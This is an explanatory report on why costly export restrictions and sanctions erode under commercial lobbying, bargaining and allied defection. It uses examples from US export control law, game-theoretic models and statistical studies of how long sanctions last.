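# How long costly export restrictions last under commercial and lobbying pressure

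## What an export restriction is and how it can weaken

In June 1989, after the Chinese army killed protesters in Beijing, Japan froze new government loans to China and the countries of the European Community agreed to stop selling it arms. Japan resumed lending the next year, but the European arms embargo is still in place.

An export restriction is a government rule that bans certain exports, such as weapons, machine tools, software or grain, to a country, firm or use, or requires a licence for them. A licence is official permission for an export that the rule would otherwise forbid. The state that imposes the restriction is the sender, and the state it is aimed at is the target. Restrictions cost the sender money because its own firms lose sales, and some weaken well before they have done what the sender wanted. The government may announce the change, or licensing officials may loosen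 the restriction in practice while the published rule stays the same. This report uses "erosion", without implying blame, for any weakening of a restriction before its stated aim is met, whether or not the law changes.

### The American machinery

Most of the later cases involve the United States export control system. Its modern form dates from 1940, when Congress let the president control exports of military equipment. Congress passed a general peacetime law in 1949. Later statutes had expiry dates, and Congress let them lapse several times, but the controls survived. Presidents used emergency powers to keep them in force for almost the whole period from 1994 to 2018, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act* (2021). The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which Congress passed as part of the National Defense Authorization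 Act (NDAA, the yearly defence policy law), has no expiry date.

The Act covers "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military applications. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces its rules. A firm must answer several questions before it ships a machine abroad.

The Commerce Control List describes each controlled product, gives it a classification number and states the reason for control. Many entries set a performance threshold above which the control applies. The reason for control and the destination usually determine whether the firm needs a licence. BIS also keeps an Entity List of foreign organisations to which exports need a licence, including some goods that could go to other organisations nearby without one. Even an unlisted product can require a licence if it is bound for a military use.

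A restriction can also weaken through exemptions, which are categories of goods, buyers or countries that it does not cover. The Strategic Trade Authorization, for example, lets exporters send certain listed items to low-risk countries without a licence once the buyer has accepted the conditions in writing. Partly because of it, the combined licensing caseload of the Commerce and State Departments fell from 104,133 in 2010 to 71,294 in 2018. This was nominally a large reduction in control, but it mostly benefited allies.

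If no exemption covers the export, the firm must apply to BIS for a license. The outcome depends heavily on the review policy, which is the stated rule for judging applications. Under a "presumption of denial", officials refuse unless the applicant persuades them otherwise, while under "case by case" review they have no default position. Two restrictions on the same goods can therefore differ greatly in which exports they allow.

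BIS has nine days to decide an application, refer it or send it back. The Departments of State, Defense and Energy then have 30 days to recommend approval or denial, and silence counts as no objection. Disputes go up through three levels of committees, and a department that loses at the highest level can appeal to the president. Commerce supplies or selects the chair at every level. Commerce also promotes American exports, a conflict that the Reagan administration tried to ease in 1985 by moving licensing into a separate unit.

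A waiver is a decision by an official, usually the president, to set aside a legal restriction in a particular case. The sanctions Congress imposed on China in 1990 barred the export of satellites for launch on Chinese rockets but let the president waive the ban in the national interest, and presidents did so repeatedly.

### What BIS can change without Congress

BIS can change nearly all of this on its own. Under the Act, as printed in the U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense* (2021), the Secretary of Commerce keeps the lists, sets licence conditions, suspends or revokes licences and creates exceptions "as warranted". The Secretary can also impose a licence requirement on a single company by sending it a notice. Another section exempts most of this work from ordinary US administrative procedure law, so BIS need not publish a draft or invite comments, and exporters cannot use that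 law to challenge a rule in court. The president must give two congressional committees advance notice of changes to the regulations, with an explanation, but the Act gives the committees no veto.

The Affiliates Rule shows how quickly a restriction can weaken. In September 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended its Entity List controls to companies at least half owned by listed firms. In November it suspended the rule for a year. A year later, BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolonged the suspension to 10 January 2027, again without prior notice or a chance for public comment, and postponed consideration of the comments already received on the original rule. Congress did not vote on any of these changes, and BIS can tighten a control just as quickly without a vote.

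Congress has limited the executive's discretion in a few places. Exports that could strengthen the military of a state sponsor of terrorism need a licence, and the State Department cannot withdraw the finding behind that requirement until the president has certified to Congress either that the government's leadership and policies have fundamentally changed, or that it has given no support to terrorism for six months and has promised to give none. Commerce must also refuse a licence for any export that would materially help a nuclear, missile, chemical or biological weapons project. For newly identified "emerging and foundational" technologies, the Act generally requires a licence for exports to any country under an American arms embargo, including China, but leaves BIS free to approve the applications.

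Congress can go further and codify a restriction, writing it into statute so that the executive cannot lift it alone. It did this in 1998, when it moved commercial communications satellites onto the munitions list.

### The routes of erosion

Most of the routes in the table leave the published rule exactly as it was.

| Route | Does the published rule change? | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Repeal or suspension | Yes | BIS has kept the Affiliates Rule suspended since November 2025. |
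| Generous licensing | No, unless the review policy changes too | BIS put the Chinese firm Huawei on the Entity List in 2019 and later licensed sales of 4G phone chips to it. |
| Exemptions | Yes, or the gap is there from the start | The European Union's 2014 arms embargo on Russia spared contracts already signed. |
| Outdated thresholds | No | American limits on the speed of a single computer lost force in the 1990s as buyers learned to link slower machines together. |
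| Redesigned products | No | After October 2022 Nvidia made versions of its AI chips for China that stayed within the new limits. |
| Weak enforcement | No | In the early 1980s Japanese officials accepted false papers for the sale of Toshiba milling machines to the Soviet Union. |
| Diversion | No | After 2022 traders in Turkey, Central Asia and Hong Kong passed Western electronics on to Russia. |
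| Allies who keep selling | No | In 1982 West European governments backed firms that supplied a Soviet gas pipeline against American orders. |

Diversion is the movement of a legally exported good to a forbidden buyer or country. It overlaps with weak enforcement, but some diversion will get past even a diligent agency. Redesigning a product so that the restriction no longer covers it is legal, and the country imposing the restriction may welcome this if it is content for the weaker product to be sold.

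Penalties help deter evasion. A wilful violation of the American rules carries up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million. The civil fine can reach $300,000 or twice the value of the deal, whichever is greater. If a seller's profit on a large illegal sale is half the price, the maximum civil fine outweighs that profit only when the chance of having to pay it is above one in four, leaving aside prison and the loss of export rights. An agency with few inspectors abroad may struggle to convince sellers that the chance is that high.

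### Life in law and effective denial

A restriction's life in law runs from the day it takes effect to the day the sender lifts it. Effective denial is the share of the target's demand for a restricted good that the restriction leaves unmet.

In a hypothetical case, buyers in the target country want 100 units of a machine in a year, and the wording of the sender's rule doesn't change during that time. Officials license 30 units, middlemen divert another 10, and manufacturers in the target country or elsewhere supply 20 that do the same job. The buyers go without the remaining 40.

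Effective denial = 1 − (licensed + diverted + replaced) ÷ demand = 1 − (30 + 10 + 20) ÷ 100 = 40 per cent

The routes interact. If officials refuse all 30 licences and the buyers give up, effective denial rises to 70 per cent. If half of those units arrive through smugglers or foreign makers instead, it rises only to 55 per cent. Changes in demand also matter. If demand doubles to 200 while the three flows hold steady, the unmet share rises to 70 per cent without any action by the sender's government.

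Effective denial is harder to measure in real cases. "Demand" means what buyers would have bought without the restriction, which nobody observes. Substitutes may also be worse than the original. If each of the 20 replacements is half as useful, they count as 10 and effective denial is 50 per cent. Stockpiles make it harder to tell when a restriction takes effect. Before American rules tightened in September 2020, Huawei had stockpiled one and a half to two years' worth of chips for its telecoms and server businesses, so the shortage came well after the rules changed.

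Secrecy also makes effective denial hard to measure. American law keeps licence applications and decisions from the public unless the Secretary of Commerce finds that releasing them is in the national interest, though congressional committees can ask for them. Smugglers hide their shipments. A restriction's dates are easy to find, but researchers often have to estimate the quantities needed to measure effective denial. A study that counted only years in force would score the invented restriction above as fully intact.

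### Who pays in the sending country

Exporting firms bear the first costs of a restriction. BIS charges no fee for a licence, but delays and lost sales can cost firms large sums. Nvidia had told investors to expect no revenue from China, yet it took $2.4 billion there from less advanced chips in the three months to October 2026, according to Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. ASML, the Dutch maker of chipmaking machines, expected about a fifth of its revenue for the year to come from China, so a tighter American policy would also cost an ally's firm if the Netherlands followed it. The losses extend to suppliers, workers and research budgets that depend on foreign sales.

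Customers lost to an export restriction may not come back. American companies made this complaint to Congress in 1969, when US controls were stricter than those of European and Japanese allies. Officials thought American products that were better than foreign ones were worth withholding, but the companies replied that this quality won them orders, and that if they waited for foreign rivals to catch up they would lose the market for good. In Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), a former congressman who voted for the 1998 satellite measure argues that it had this effect, because foreign manufacturers built a separate supply chain and advertised satellites free of American parts. He is writing to oppose new chip controls. A telecoms slump also hit the satellite industry in the early 2000s, so it is hard to tell how much of the damage the measure caused.

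Retaliation by the target country also imposes costs on firms that never sold it anything. When China restricts exports of rare earths, the metals used in strong magnets, makers of cars and electric motors face higher costs.

### Why an end is not always a failure

A restriction that ends because it has achieved its aim has not eroded. There is also little reason to keep a restriction once the danger it addressed has gone. For example, CoCom, the committee through which the United States and its allies coordinated export controls on communist states, dissolved in 1994, after the Soviet Union broke up.

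The 2018 Act gives the government reasons to loosen controls. It directs the government to use export controls only after full consideration of their economic impact and only to the extent necessary, and it describes unilateral controls on goods that are widely available abroad as generally less effective. If the United States proposes a newly identified technology for an international control list and the other members have not added it within three years, the responsible agency may reconsider whether to keep controlling it unilaterally. Under American regulations, a product has "foreign availability" if a comparable one can be obtained from a non-American source in quantities large enough to make the control ineffective. In the invented case, foreign makers able to supply all 100 units would bring effective denial to zero, and lifting the rule would return sales to the sender's firms with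 little loss of security. Evidence of foreign availability can be unreliable, because firms that want the sale have an incentive to call a foreign product comparable, while officials who want the control have an incentive to find it inferior.

Restrictions suspended as part of a bargain are harder to classify. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026) describes the suspension of that rule as part of a trade in which China suspended its restrictions on rare earths. On the day BIS extended its suspension, Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026) reported that China had extended a suspension of its own by two months. By the definition used here, the American suspension is erosion because the rule stopped operating before it had achieved its purpose. The exchange may still have been a good one if the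 rare earths were worth more to the United States than the control.

Officials may issue the same notice whether they gave in to lobbyists, changed their minds or struck a bargain. Telling these apart requires other evidence: whether the target changed its conduct first, whether foreign supply had really grown, who asked for the change and what officials wrote to one another at the time. For the Affiliates Rule, Crowell & Moring point out that BIS gave no substantive public reason for the extension.

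## Theory: why pressure to relax builds, and what can resist it

Economists and political scientists have mostly studied economic sanctions, which a sender imposes to make the target change a policy. They attribute the weakening of sanctions to lobbying by exporters, promises by political leaders, governments' difficulty policing their own firms, and competition among allies for the same customers. Sanctions can end when the target gives in, but a restriction meant only to keep a technology out of the target's hands has no such end point, so its supporters have to keep winning the argument for it at home.

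### Exporters against everyone else

Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that small groups organise more easily than large ones. Each member of a small group receives a large share of what the group wins and so has reason to contribute to the campaign. Most people in a large group gain too little to bother and leave the work to others, which economists call free riding. *The Theory of International Economic Sanctions* (Kaempfer and Lowenberg, 1988) analyses sanctions using public choice, the branch of economics that treats politicians and lobbies as pursuing their own interests.

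*Sanctioning South Africa* (1989) assumes that politicians respond to competing groups and extend a sanction until extending it further would hurt its opponents as much as it would help its supporters. If every group lobbied equally well, a sanction whose losses exceeded its gains would fail. But producers usually beat consumers because they are fewer and can keep one another from free riding.

Kaempfer and Lowenberg divide the supporters of sanctions by motive. People with a "noble" interest want the target to change its conduct. People with a "symbolic" interest get satisfaction from their government's stand, even if it has no effect. People with a "base" interest gain money, as a steelmaker does when sanctions shut out a foreign competitor. Sanctions reduce total income, so the idealists usually need partners with other motives to get them adopted. An export restriction makes that coalition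 harder to assemble because it protects no domestic industry from imports, and the firms that lose foreign customers are the kind of small, organised group that lobbies well. Domestic buyers gain if the goods become cheaper, but they are often numerous and scattered.

An invented case shows how lopsided the incentives can be. Suppose a control costs one firm $6 billion in profit a year, and the firm can spend $10 million on a campaign for one year's relief. Let Δp be the amount by which the campaign raises the chance of getting it. The campaign pays if

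Δp × $6 billion > $10 million, or Δp > 10 ÷ 6,000 ≈ 0.17 percentage points.

Suppose an export control costs a firm $6 billion a year. A $10 million lobbying campaign breaks even if it raises the chance of ending the control by 1 in 600, or about 0.17 percentage points. Suppose also that the control gives a country of 330 million people $12 billion worth of security a year, twice what it costs the firm. Each person's share is about $36, so the campaign costs each of them an expected 6 cents. Their combined expected loss is $20 million, twice what the firm spends on the campaign, but hardly anyone will write to a legislator over 6 cents.

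Pressure should be strongest where one or two companies make most of the sales. If 20 equal firms shared the $6 billion loss instead, each would lose $300 million, and a firm that paid for the whole campaign would need it to raise the chance of relief by 3.3 percentage points to break even.

These calculations show why firms lobby, but not whether their lobbying succeeds. No researcher could detect a change of 0.17 percentage points in the probability of a policy decision, so a large lobbying budget is consistent with almost no influence. The calculations also leave out rival lobbying campaigns.

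Kaempfer and Lowenberg compared their theory with the sanctions that Western governments imposed on South Africa in 1986. Seven of the nine categories of restricted goods were imports, including steel and textiles, whose domestic producers were already strongly protectionist. Several governments also banned oil exports, though the United States and most of the European Community exported little or no oil. The bans on coal and uranium imports fit the theory less well, because the power companies that bought these fuels had reason to object. Kaempfer and Lowenberg suggest that anti-nuclear campaigners may have favoured the uranium ban, and that North American coal exporters may have hoped Europe would copy the coal ban and buy from them instead. These guesses may be right, but the theory is hard to refute if an interested party can be found to explain any outcome. In other sanctions, governments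 have often preferred export controls to import bans, partly because trade agreements and American law make import bans harder to impose and partly because export controls are easier to reverse.

The symbolic motive also affects how restrictions erode. People who value the stand itself will notice a repeal, but few follow licensing decisions, which the American government mostly keeps secret. A government under pressure from exporters can try to satisfy both groups by keeping the rule and granting licenses generously.

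Drezner (2000) argues in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and Multilateral Sanctions* that pressure tends to grow with time. Industries that trade with the target oppose the sanctions from the start, and if the target does not change its behaviour, they can add that the sanctions have failed. They can also trade favours with exporters who dislike trade restrictions in general, and in April 1997 American businesses formed a standing coalition against most economic sanctions. Smuggling adds to the pressure because it enriches people outside the state's control and gives the government a reason to legalise the trade. This growth may have a limit, because a firm whose customers have switched to foreign suppliers for good has less to regain. In the example above, the $6 billion at stake would shrink as customers left.

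### Public promises and people who profit

Leaders can make a restriction harder to relax by promising in public to keep it. Political scientists call the political harm a leader suffers at home for breaking such a promise an audience cost. Dorussen and Mo's *Ending Economic Sanctions* (2001) models the end of sanctions as part of a bargain between two governments over a disputed policy. Each government wants to convince the other that it cannot move far from its preferred outcome, and can do so by tying itself to domestic groups that care about the dispute.

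Suppose the sender's leader has promised to keep a restriction. Lifting it would bring the leader trade and goodwill worth 4 points, but breaking the promise would lose the leader 5 points of support. The leader will therefore keep the restriction unless the target offers a concession worth more than 1 point. Without the promise, the target could have got relief without conceding anything. If the target's leader has promised not to make concessions, neither side may be able to offer enough, and the restriction stays even though both countries would do better without it.

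Dorussen and Mo identify rent-seeking, the pursuit of gains that exist only because of a government rule, as another source of commitment. Sanctions create such gains, which a government can turn into political support. Under an export restriction, the beneficiaries might be domestic buyers who get scarce goods sooner or more cheaply. Because these buyers would lose from repeal, a restriction that begins with few organised defenders can acquire some. In data on sanctions that began between 1914 and 1990, Dorussen and Mo found clear evidence that commitment strategies affected how long the sanctions lasted.

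A promise has less force once the leader who made it leaves office, and it works only to the extent that voters notice when it is broken. A leader who has promised to withhold "advanced" machines can gradually raise the threshold for what counts as advanced, allowing more machines to be exported. Promises can also favour relaxation, as when Ronald Reagan campaigned in 1980 on lifting the American grain embargo against the Soviet Union.

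Morgan and Krustev (2011), in *Ending Economic Coercion*, argue that bargaining matters most early in a dispute and that changes in domestic coalitions matter more as it drags on. Two governments that could reach a deal should not need decades to do it, and domestic coalitions seldom change within weeks. If this is right, an election would affect an old restriction more than a new offer from the target would.

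*How Do International Sanctions End?* (Grauvogel and Attia, 2020) argues against treating the end of sanctions as a single event settled by rational bargaining. For example, Barack Obama lifted some financial and travel restrictions on Cuba, and Donald Trump then imposed new ones. A model with a single end date would miss both changes if the main embargo stayed in force.

### Policing one's own exporters

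How much a restriction hurts the target depends on firms as well as governments. Morgan and Bapat (2003), in *Imposing Sanctions*, model a game between a sanctioning government and a domestic firm that can obey the law or evade it. The government can impose costs on the target only as far as it can get the firm to give up the trade.

Bapat and Kwon (2014), in *When Are Sanctions Effective?*, argue that governments are often reluctant to enforce the sanctions they impose because losing business with the target can make their own firms less competitive. They conclude that sanctions are more likely to succeed when the sanctioning country's firms hold a moderate share of the target's market.

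A restriction might work best when the sender's firms hold a moderate share of the target's market. For example, a target might spend $10 billion a year on a type of machine. If the sender's firms supply 10 per cent, strict enforcement costs them $1 billion in sales, but foreign competitors can probably fill the gap, so the target loses little. If they supply 90 per cent, competitors cannot quickly replace them and the target suffers badly, but the firms lose $9 billion in sales, which gives their government a strong reason to enforce the restriction loosely. At 40 or 50 per cent, the restriction may still hurt the target while causing losses the sender will accept.

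Bapat and Kwon also conclude that governments are likely to impose sanctions only when conditions do not favour success. Drezner (2003), in *The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion*, gives a reason to expect this. A target that would rather concede than suffer sanctions has an incentive to concede when threatened, so governments mostly impose sanctions on targets determined to resist. Studies of imposed sanctions are therefore biased towards hard cases. The bias should be weaker for a restriction whose only purpose is denial, because the target cannot avoid it by conceding.

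### Allies who could sell instead

Several countries can deny a good more thoroughly than one can, provided they all keep enforcing the restrictions. Drezner compares the enforcement of joint sanctions to the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do worse if they both defect than if they both cooperate.

Suppose two allies make the same machine, and each decides every year whether to sell it to the target. If both refuse, each gets R, the reward. If both sell, each gets P, the punishment. If only one sells, the seller gets T, the temptation, and the other gets S, the lowest of the four. Let T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0. In a single year, an ally always gets more by selling, because it gets 5 instead of 3 if the other refuses and 1 instead of 0 if the other sells.

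Allies deal with one another for many years, however. The discount factor, δ, is the weight a government puts on next year's payoff relative to this year's. It lies between 0 and 1, and it falls when a government is impatient or doubts that the arrangement will last. Suppose each ally refuses to sell until the other sells, and from then on sells every year. Refusing for good is worth R + δR + δ²R + …, which equals R ÷ (1 − δ). Selling brings T once and P every year afterwards, which is worth T + δP ÷ (1 − δ). Refusing is at least as good when

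δ ≥ (T − R) ÷ (T − P) = (5 − 3) ÷ (5 − 1) = 0.5.

An ally with a discount factor of 0.6 gets 7.5 by refusing to sell and 6.5 by selling, so it refuses. At 0.4 it gets 5 by refusing and about 5.7 by selling, so it sells. Modest changes in the game greatly change the discount factor at which the ally switches from selling to refusing.

| Change | New value | Lowest δ at which restraint can hold |
|---|---|---|
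| None | – | 0.50 |
| The target pays a premium to an ally that breaks ranks | T = 7 | 0.67 |
| Outside suppliers make joint restraint less useful | R = 2 | 0.75 |
| Secret sales go unnoticed for two years | Two years of T before P | 0.71 |
| A defector loses standing with its partners | T = 4 | 0.33 |
| The leading country pays its ally to hold firm | R = 4 | 0.25 |

After the United States embargoed grain sales to the Soviet Union, Soviet buyers offered Argentina such a premium, 25 per cent above the market price. Argentina abandoned its pledge of restraint, and other exporters followed. Drezner explains such cascades with the political scientist Lisa Martin's idea that each country gains more from taking part in sanctions when more of the others do. One departure therefore lowers R for everyone who remains. In a larger coalition, a defector can also pick up more business, and members find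 it harder to watch one another.

The formula shows that restraint can last, but both allies selling every year is also a stable outcome, so each needs some confidence that the other intends to keep restricting sales. The punishment in the model is credible because an ally whose partner is selling does better by selling too, but carrying it out ends the restriction. Allies could instead threaten a defector with separate sanctions. Drezner doubts that they would follow through, because their incentives change after the defection.

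Martin (1993), in *Credibility, Costs, and Institutions*, examines how sanctions coalitions form. One country usually takes the lead, while the others would rather free ride. The leader offers them payments or threatens penalties on other matters, but they must believe it will follow through. It can convince them by choosing measures that are costly to itself or by working through an international institution, because it would then face high audience costs for backing out. In 99 cases of sanctions since 1945, Martin found that costly measures coincided with high levels of cooperation. The causation could partly run the other way, with leaders accepting heavier costs once others have joined. She also notes that disputes in which no country took the lead may be missing from the data.

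The losses of the leading country's own firms create pressure to relax the restriction, but Martin argues that they also help persuade allies to join. If that country exempts its own exporters, it saves them money but gives allies a reason to doubt its commitment.

Institutions can help keep a coalition together after it forms. According to Drezner, they channel money to wavering members, such as Jordan and Turkey during the sanctions on Iraq. They also let members reassure one another and give politicians a reason to refuse lobbyists at home. Without that support, he argues, a coalition can do worse than a country acting alone, because the target waits for it to fall apart: "a small and sturdy stick is better than a large and brittle one." Institutions do less to stop private smugglers. During the United Nations sanctions on Yugoslavia, more than a thousand loaded trucks reportedly passed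 between Macedonia and Serbia in a typical week.

An institution can also make a restriction too rigid. Members often unite around a principle, and a compromise that breaches it may split them. In late 1990 Iraq offered to leave all of Kuwait except two islands. Drezner points out that the allies had to reject the offer whatever its merits, because they had built their coalition on the defence of sovereignty.

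Walentek (2019), in *Instrumental or Symbolic?*, contrasts two reasons governments cooperate on sanctions. They may want to coerce the target and rely on repeated dealings and reputation to keep one another cooperating, or they may want the approval of voters at home. A government that mainly wants approval has less reason to care whether goods still reach the target, so it may keep the sanctions in place but neglect enforcement.

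Restrictions should also last longer, and win fewer concessions, when the sender and the target expect future conflict with each other. Drezner argues that long-standing rivals tend to see any gain for the other side as a loss for themselves, and they fear that a concession now will weaken them in the next dispute. The sender should therefore accept higher costs before it relaxes a restriction, and the target should hold out longer before it gives in. An ally that does not expect the same conflict gets less from joint restraint, so the leader's fear of the target will not keep the ally from relaxing its own restrictions.

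A powerful sender can sometimes get firms in allied countries to comply without their governments' consent. *Extraterritorial trade sanctions* (Janeba, 2023) describes how the United States, after leaving the nuclear agreement with Iran in 2018, threatened to cut foreign firms off from American business or freeze their American assets if they kept trading with Iran. European firms chose the larger American market. The threat depends on this difference in market size, and would be less effective against a firm that earned more in the target country than in the sender's.

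### Who has to act

How long a restriction lasts depends partly on who must act to change it, and on what happens if nobody does. Exporters need to persuade only one official if that official can relax the restriction, but once Congress has codified it, they normally need majorities in both chambers and the president's signature. Suppose the official, each chamber and the president each have a 30 per cent chance of agreeing to a relaxation in a given year, independently of one another. The chance of relaxation that year is then 30 per cent if the official decides alone, but 2.7 per cent (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3) if both chambers and the president must agree. Real politicians influence one another, so the gap is usually smaller. The need for agreement also helps exporters before a restriction becomes law, because they can usually stop a bill by winning over one chamber. They should therefore find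 it easier to prevent codification than to reverse it.

When allies impose a restriction jointly, its duration depends heavily on whether it continues or expires by default. Suppose 27 governments can lift a restriction only by unanimous vote. If each is 90 per cent likely to favour lifting it, independently of the rest, the chance that all agree is about 6 per cent. If the restriction instead expires unless all 27 vote to renew it, and each is 99 per cent likely to agree, renewal passes only about 76 per cent of the time. A single government's veto therefore preserves the restriction under the first rule but ends it under the second. In practice, the others can offer a dissenter concessions in return for its vote.

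Writing an export restriction into law protects its wording better than it protects its effectiveness in keeping goods from targeted buyers. Officials still interpret definitions, grant whatever waivers the statute allows and decide how many inspectors to send abroad. Exporters who cannot get the law repealed can lobby over those decisions instead. A statute is also slow to amend, so if Congress sets a performance threshold in law and buyers learn to get around it, officials may have to wait for Congress to act again.

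### Lobbying or a change of mind

Exporters may lobby hard for a relaxation that officials would have made anyway. The officials may now think the danger is smaller, expect continued sales to keep the target dependent, or want better relations with it.

When a new leader relaxes a restriction soon after an election, the timing does not show whether the cause was a change of aims or commercial pressure, because the leader may have won votes or donations by promising to relax it. Reagan's pledge to lift the grain embargo expressed a different policy and also appealed to farmers who had lost sales.

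The choice of goods is better evidence of why a government relaxed its restrictions. If lobbying drove the decision, relief should favour products whose makers had lost the most money and pass over equally harmless products that no large producer makes. If officials had revised their view of the danger, relief should cover goods of similar military value, whoever makes them. A new threat assessment that predates the companies' campaign would also suggest that officials changed their minds. Objections from defence officials who saw no new facts would suggest lobbying. If the relief was part of a bargain with the target, the target should make a matching concession, and the sender should be ready to restore the restriction if the target breaks its side.

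The explanations can overlap. Lobbyists bring officials information about foreign competitors and lost research money, some of it accurate, and an official persuaded by that information has changed his mind because of lobbying. So even when officials sincerely believed in their decision, lobbying may still have influenced them. Researchers would need to know whether the officials would have reached the same view without it. They can come closest by comparing restrictions on goods that posed similar dangers but mattered very differently to exporters.

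The lobbying account explains why exporters push to relax restrictions much better than it explains why they succeed. They lose money under most serious restrictions, including some that last for decades, so their losses alone cannot explain why some restrictions weaken and others hold.

### Predictions that evidence could refute

The table compares restrictions with similar aims, on goods that pose similar dangers.

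| Explanation | Prediction | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Exporters' lobbying | Restrictions weaken sooner when a few firms bear most of the losses. | Goods without an organised seller win relief just as often. |
| Public commitment | Leaders who promised to keep a restriction relax it less readily than successors who made no such promise. | Leaders break these promises as readily as their successors relax the rules. |
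| Weak enforcement | Senders police their firms less strictly when those firms dominate the target's market. | Near-monopoly suppliers face enforcement as strict as firms with moderate shares. |
| Defection by allies | Coalitions without an institution break up sooner, and one departure leads to others. | Informal coalitions last just as long, or departures remain isolated. |
| Power over the status quo | A rule that one official can change weakens sooner than one that needs a legislature or every ally. | Codified and unanimous rules weaken just as quickly. |
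| Changed aims | Relief follows a new view of the danger and covers similar goods, whoever makes them. | Relief goes to the firms with the largest losses while official assessments stay the same. |

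## Statistical studies of how long sanctions last

Political scientists have tested some of these explanations on databases of past sanctions, most of them meant to change the target's conduct. They use survival analysis, a set of methods from medical research for studying how long patients live after different treatments. In the sanctions studies, these methods are used to analyze how long it takes the sender to lift a sanction.

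### Measuring survival

The basic quantity is the hazard rate, the chance that a restriction still in force ends in the next period, usually a year. If the hazard rate is h every year, the share of restrictions still in force after t years is

S(t) = (1 − h)^t

At a yearly hazard of 20 per cent, about 33 per cent of restrictions survive five years (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). At 3 per cent, about 86 per cent do.

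| Yearly hazard | In force after 5 years | In force after 10 years | Half have ended after about |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 86% | 74% | 23 years |
| 12.5% | 51% | 26% | 5 years |
| 20% | 33% | 11% | 3 years |

Many sanctions are still in force when the data end. Statisticians call these cases censored, and leaving them out makes sanctions look much shorter-lived than they are. Suppose ten restrictions began ten years ago. Five ended, after 1, 2, 2, 3 and 4 years, and the other five are still in force. The five that ended lasted 2.4 years on average, but that figure leaves out the five that lasted longest. Survival analysis includes the years those five have been in force so far. The ten restrictions were in force for a total of 12 + 50 = 62 years and five ended, so the estimated hazard, the rate at which restrictions end, is 5 ÷ 62, or about 8 per cent a year. If that rate held, the average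 restriction would last over 12 years.

Researchers compare groups of restrictions by estimating a hazard ratio, which is the hazard rate in one group divided by the rate in another. If the hazard is 10 per cent in an ordinary year and 15 per cent in a year with a new leader, the ratio is 1.5. A ratio above 1 means that restrictions in the first group end sooner, and a ratio below 1 means that they last longer. The effect of a given ratio on survival depends on the starting hazard. Raising the hazard from 10 to 15 per cent cuts the share of restrictions still in place after five years from 59 to 44 per cent, while raising it from 2 to 3 per cent cuts that share only from 90 to 86 per cent.

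### Average durations

*Easier In Than Out* (Attia and Grauvogel, 2019) examines 292 sanctions that the United States, the European Union, the United Nations and regional organisations imposed or maintained between 1990 and 2015. They had lifted about 85 per cent of these sanctions by 2018.

| Sender | Cases | Average duration | Yearly hazard that would give this average |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 150 | 8 years | 12.5% |
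| United Nations | 32 | 7 years | 14% |
| European Union | 75 | 6 years | 17% |
| Regional organisations | 35 | 5 years | 20% |

The last column assumes a constant hazard, h, so the average life is 1 ÷ h. If the averages count sanctions still in force only up to the end of the data, the true averages are longer and the hazards lower.

These senders impose sanctions for different reasons, so average durations are a poor guide to how committed they are. Many EU and regional sanctions respond to coups and end when civilian rule returns, so a short duration reflects success rather than weakening commitment. The African Union's sanctions on Mauritania, Guinea and Niger, for example, began between 2005 and 2010 and each lasted no more than two years.

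Fewer than half of the 292 sanctions ended because the target made meaningful concessions. Senders lifted about 85 per cent of the sanctions, so they must have lifted at least a third of the total without such concessions. The success rate is lower in another database, Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions (TIES), where about 30 per cent of imposed sanctions end with the sender's goals wholly or partly met, according to Grauvogel and Attia. Some of the gap probably arises because somebody has to judge how large a concession must be to count.

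The researchers behind the 292 cases later built the International Sanctions Termination (IST) dataset, which covers 1990 to 2018. It holds 399 cases, and Attia and Grauvogel count each sender as a separate case when several act against the same country. According to *The Termination of International Sanctions*, a project page of the German Institute of Global and Area Studies (GIGA), just over 74 per cent had been lifted by 2018. The share may be lower than the earlier 85 per cent because the newer dataset includes sanctions from 2016 to 2018, which had had little time to end, and not because sanctions had become harder to end. At a yearly hazard of 12.5 per cent, two-thirds of sanctions are still in force after three years.

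In more recent data, the hazard rate itself does appear to have fallen. Yalcin, Felbermayr and colleagues (2025), in *The Global Sanctions Data Base*, recorded 1,547 cases from 1950 to 2023 and found that senders lifted very few existing sanctions between 2021 and 2023. The number in force grew by 31, 25 and 23 per cent in those three years, so it doubled. They think the most likely reason so few ended is lasting political and economic uncertainty. One more official document against the same target can count as a new case in their database, and they warn against using the number of cases to measure economic impact. Still, a hazard rate estimated from 1990 to 2018 may be too high for a restriction imposed in the 2020s.

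The next release of the Global Sanctions Data Base runs to the end of 2025, has 1,794 cases, and records the months when each sanction began and ended, where the compilers could find them. In yearly data, a measure that lasted about six weeks, as the Affiliates Rule did before its suspension, can look the same as one that lasted most of a year.

### Leaders, regimes and two ways to end

If public promises bind the leaders who make them, sanctions should end more often after a change of leader. McGillivray and Stam (2004), in *Political Institutions, Coercive Diplomacy, and the Duration of Economic Sanctions*, tested this with a hazard model on 47 sanctions and 272 observations. A change of leader was strongly associated with the end of sanctions in non-democratic countries, whether senders or targets, but not in democracies. McGillivray and Stam attribute the difference to the coalitions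 that keep leaders in power. A new autocrat may rely on a different small circle of supporters, whereas a new president or prime minister answers to much the same electorate as the last one. However, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect in democracies, because 47 cases are few once they are divided by the type of government on each side.

*The termination of international sanctions* (Attia, Grauvogel and von Soest, 2020) separates sanctions that end because the target complies from those that end because the sender capitulates, giving up without getting what it wanted. It uses a competing-risks model, which estimates a hazard rate for each kind of ending. Chiozza and Goemans use the same technique in *Leaders and International Conflict* for the different ways political leaders lose office.

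Targets were significantly more likely to comply when their economies were weak and their politics volatile, whereas senders were more likely to capitulate after a change in their own leadership or when they were politically aligned with the target. The finding on leadership change is hard to reconcile with McGillivray and Stam's, because this group's data centre on American, European and UN sanctions, and most of the senders' national leaders are democratic.

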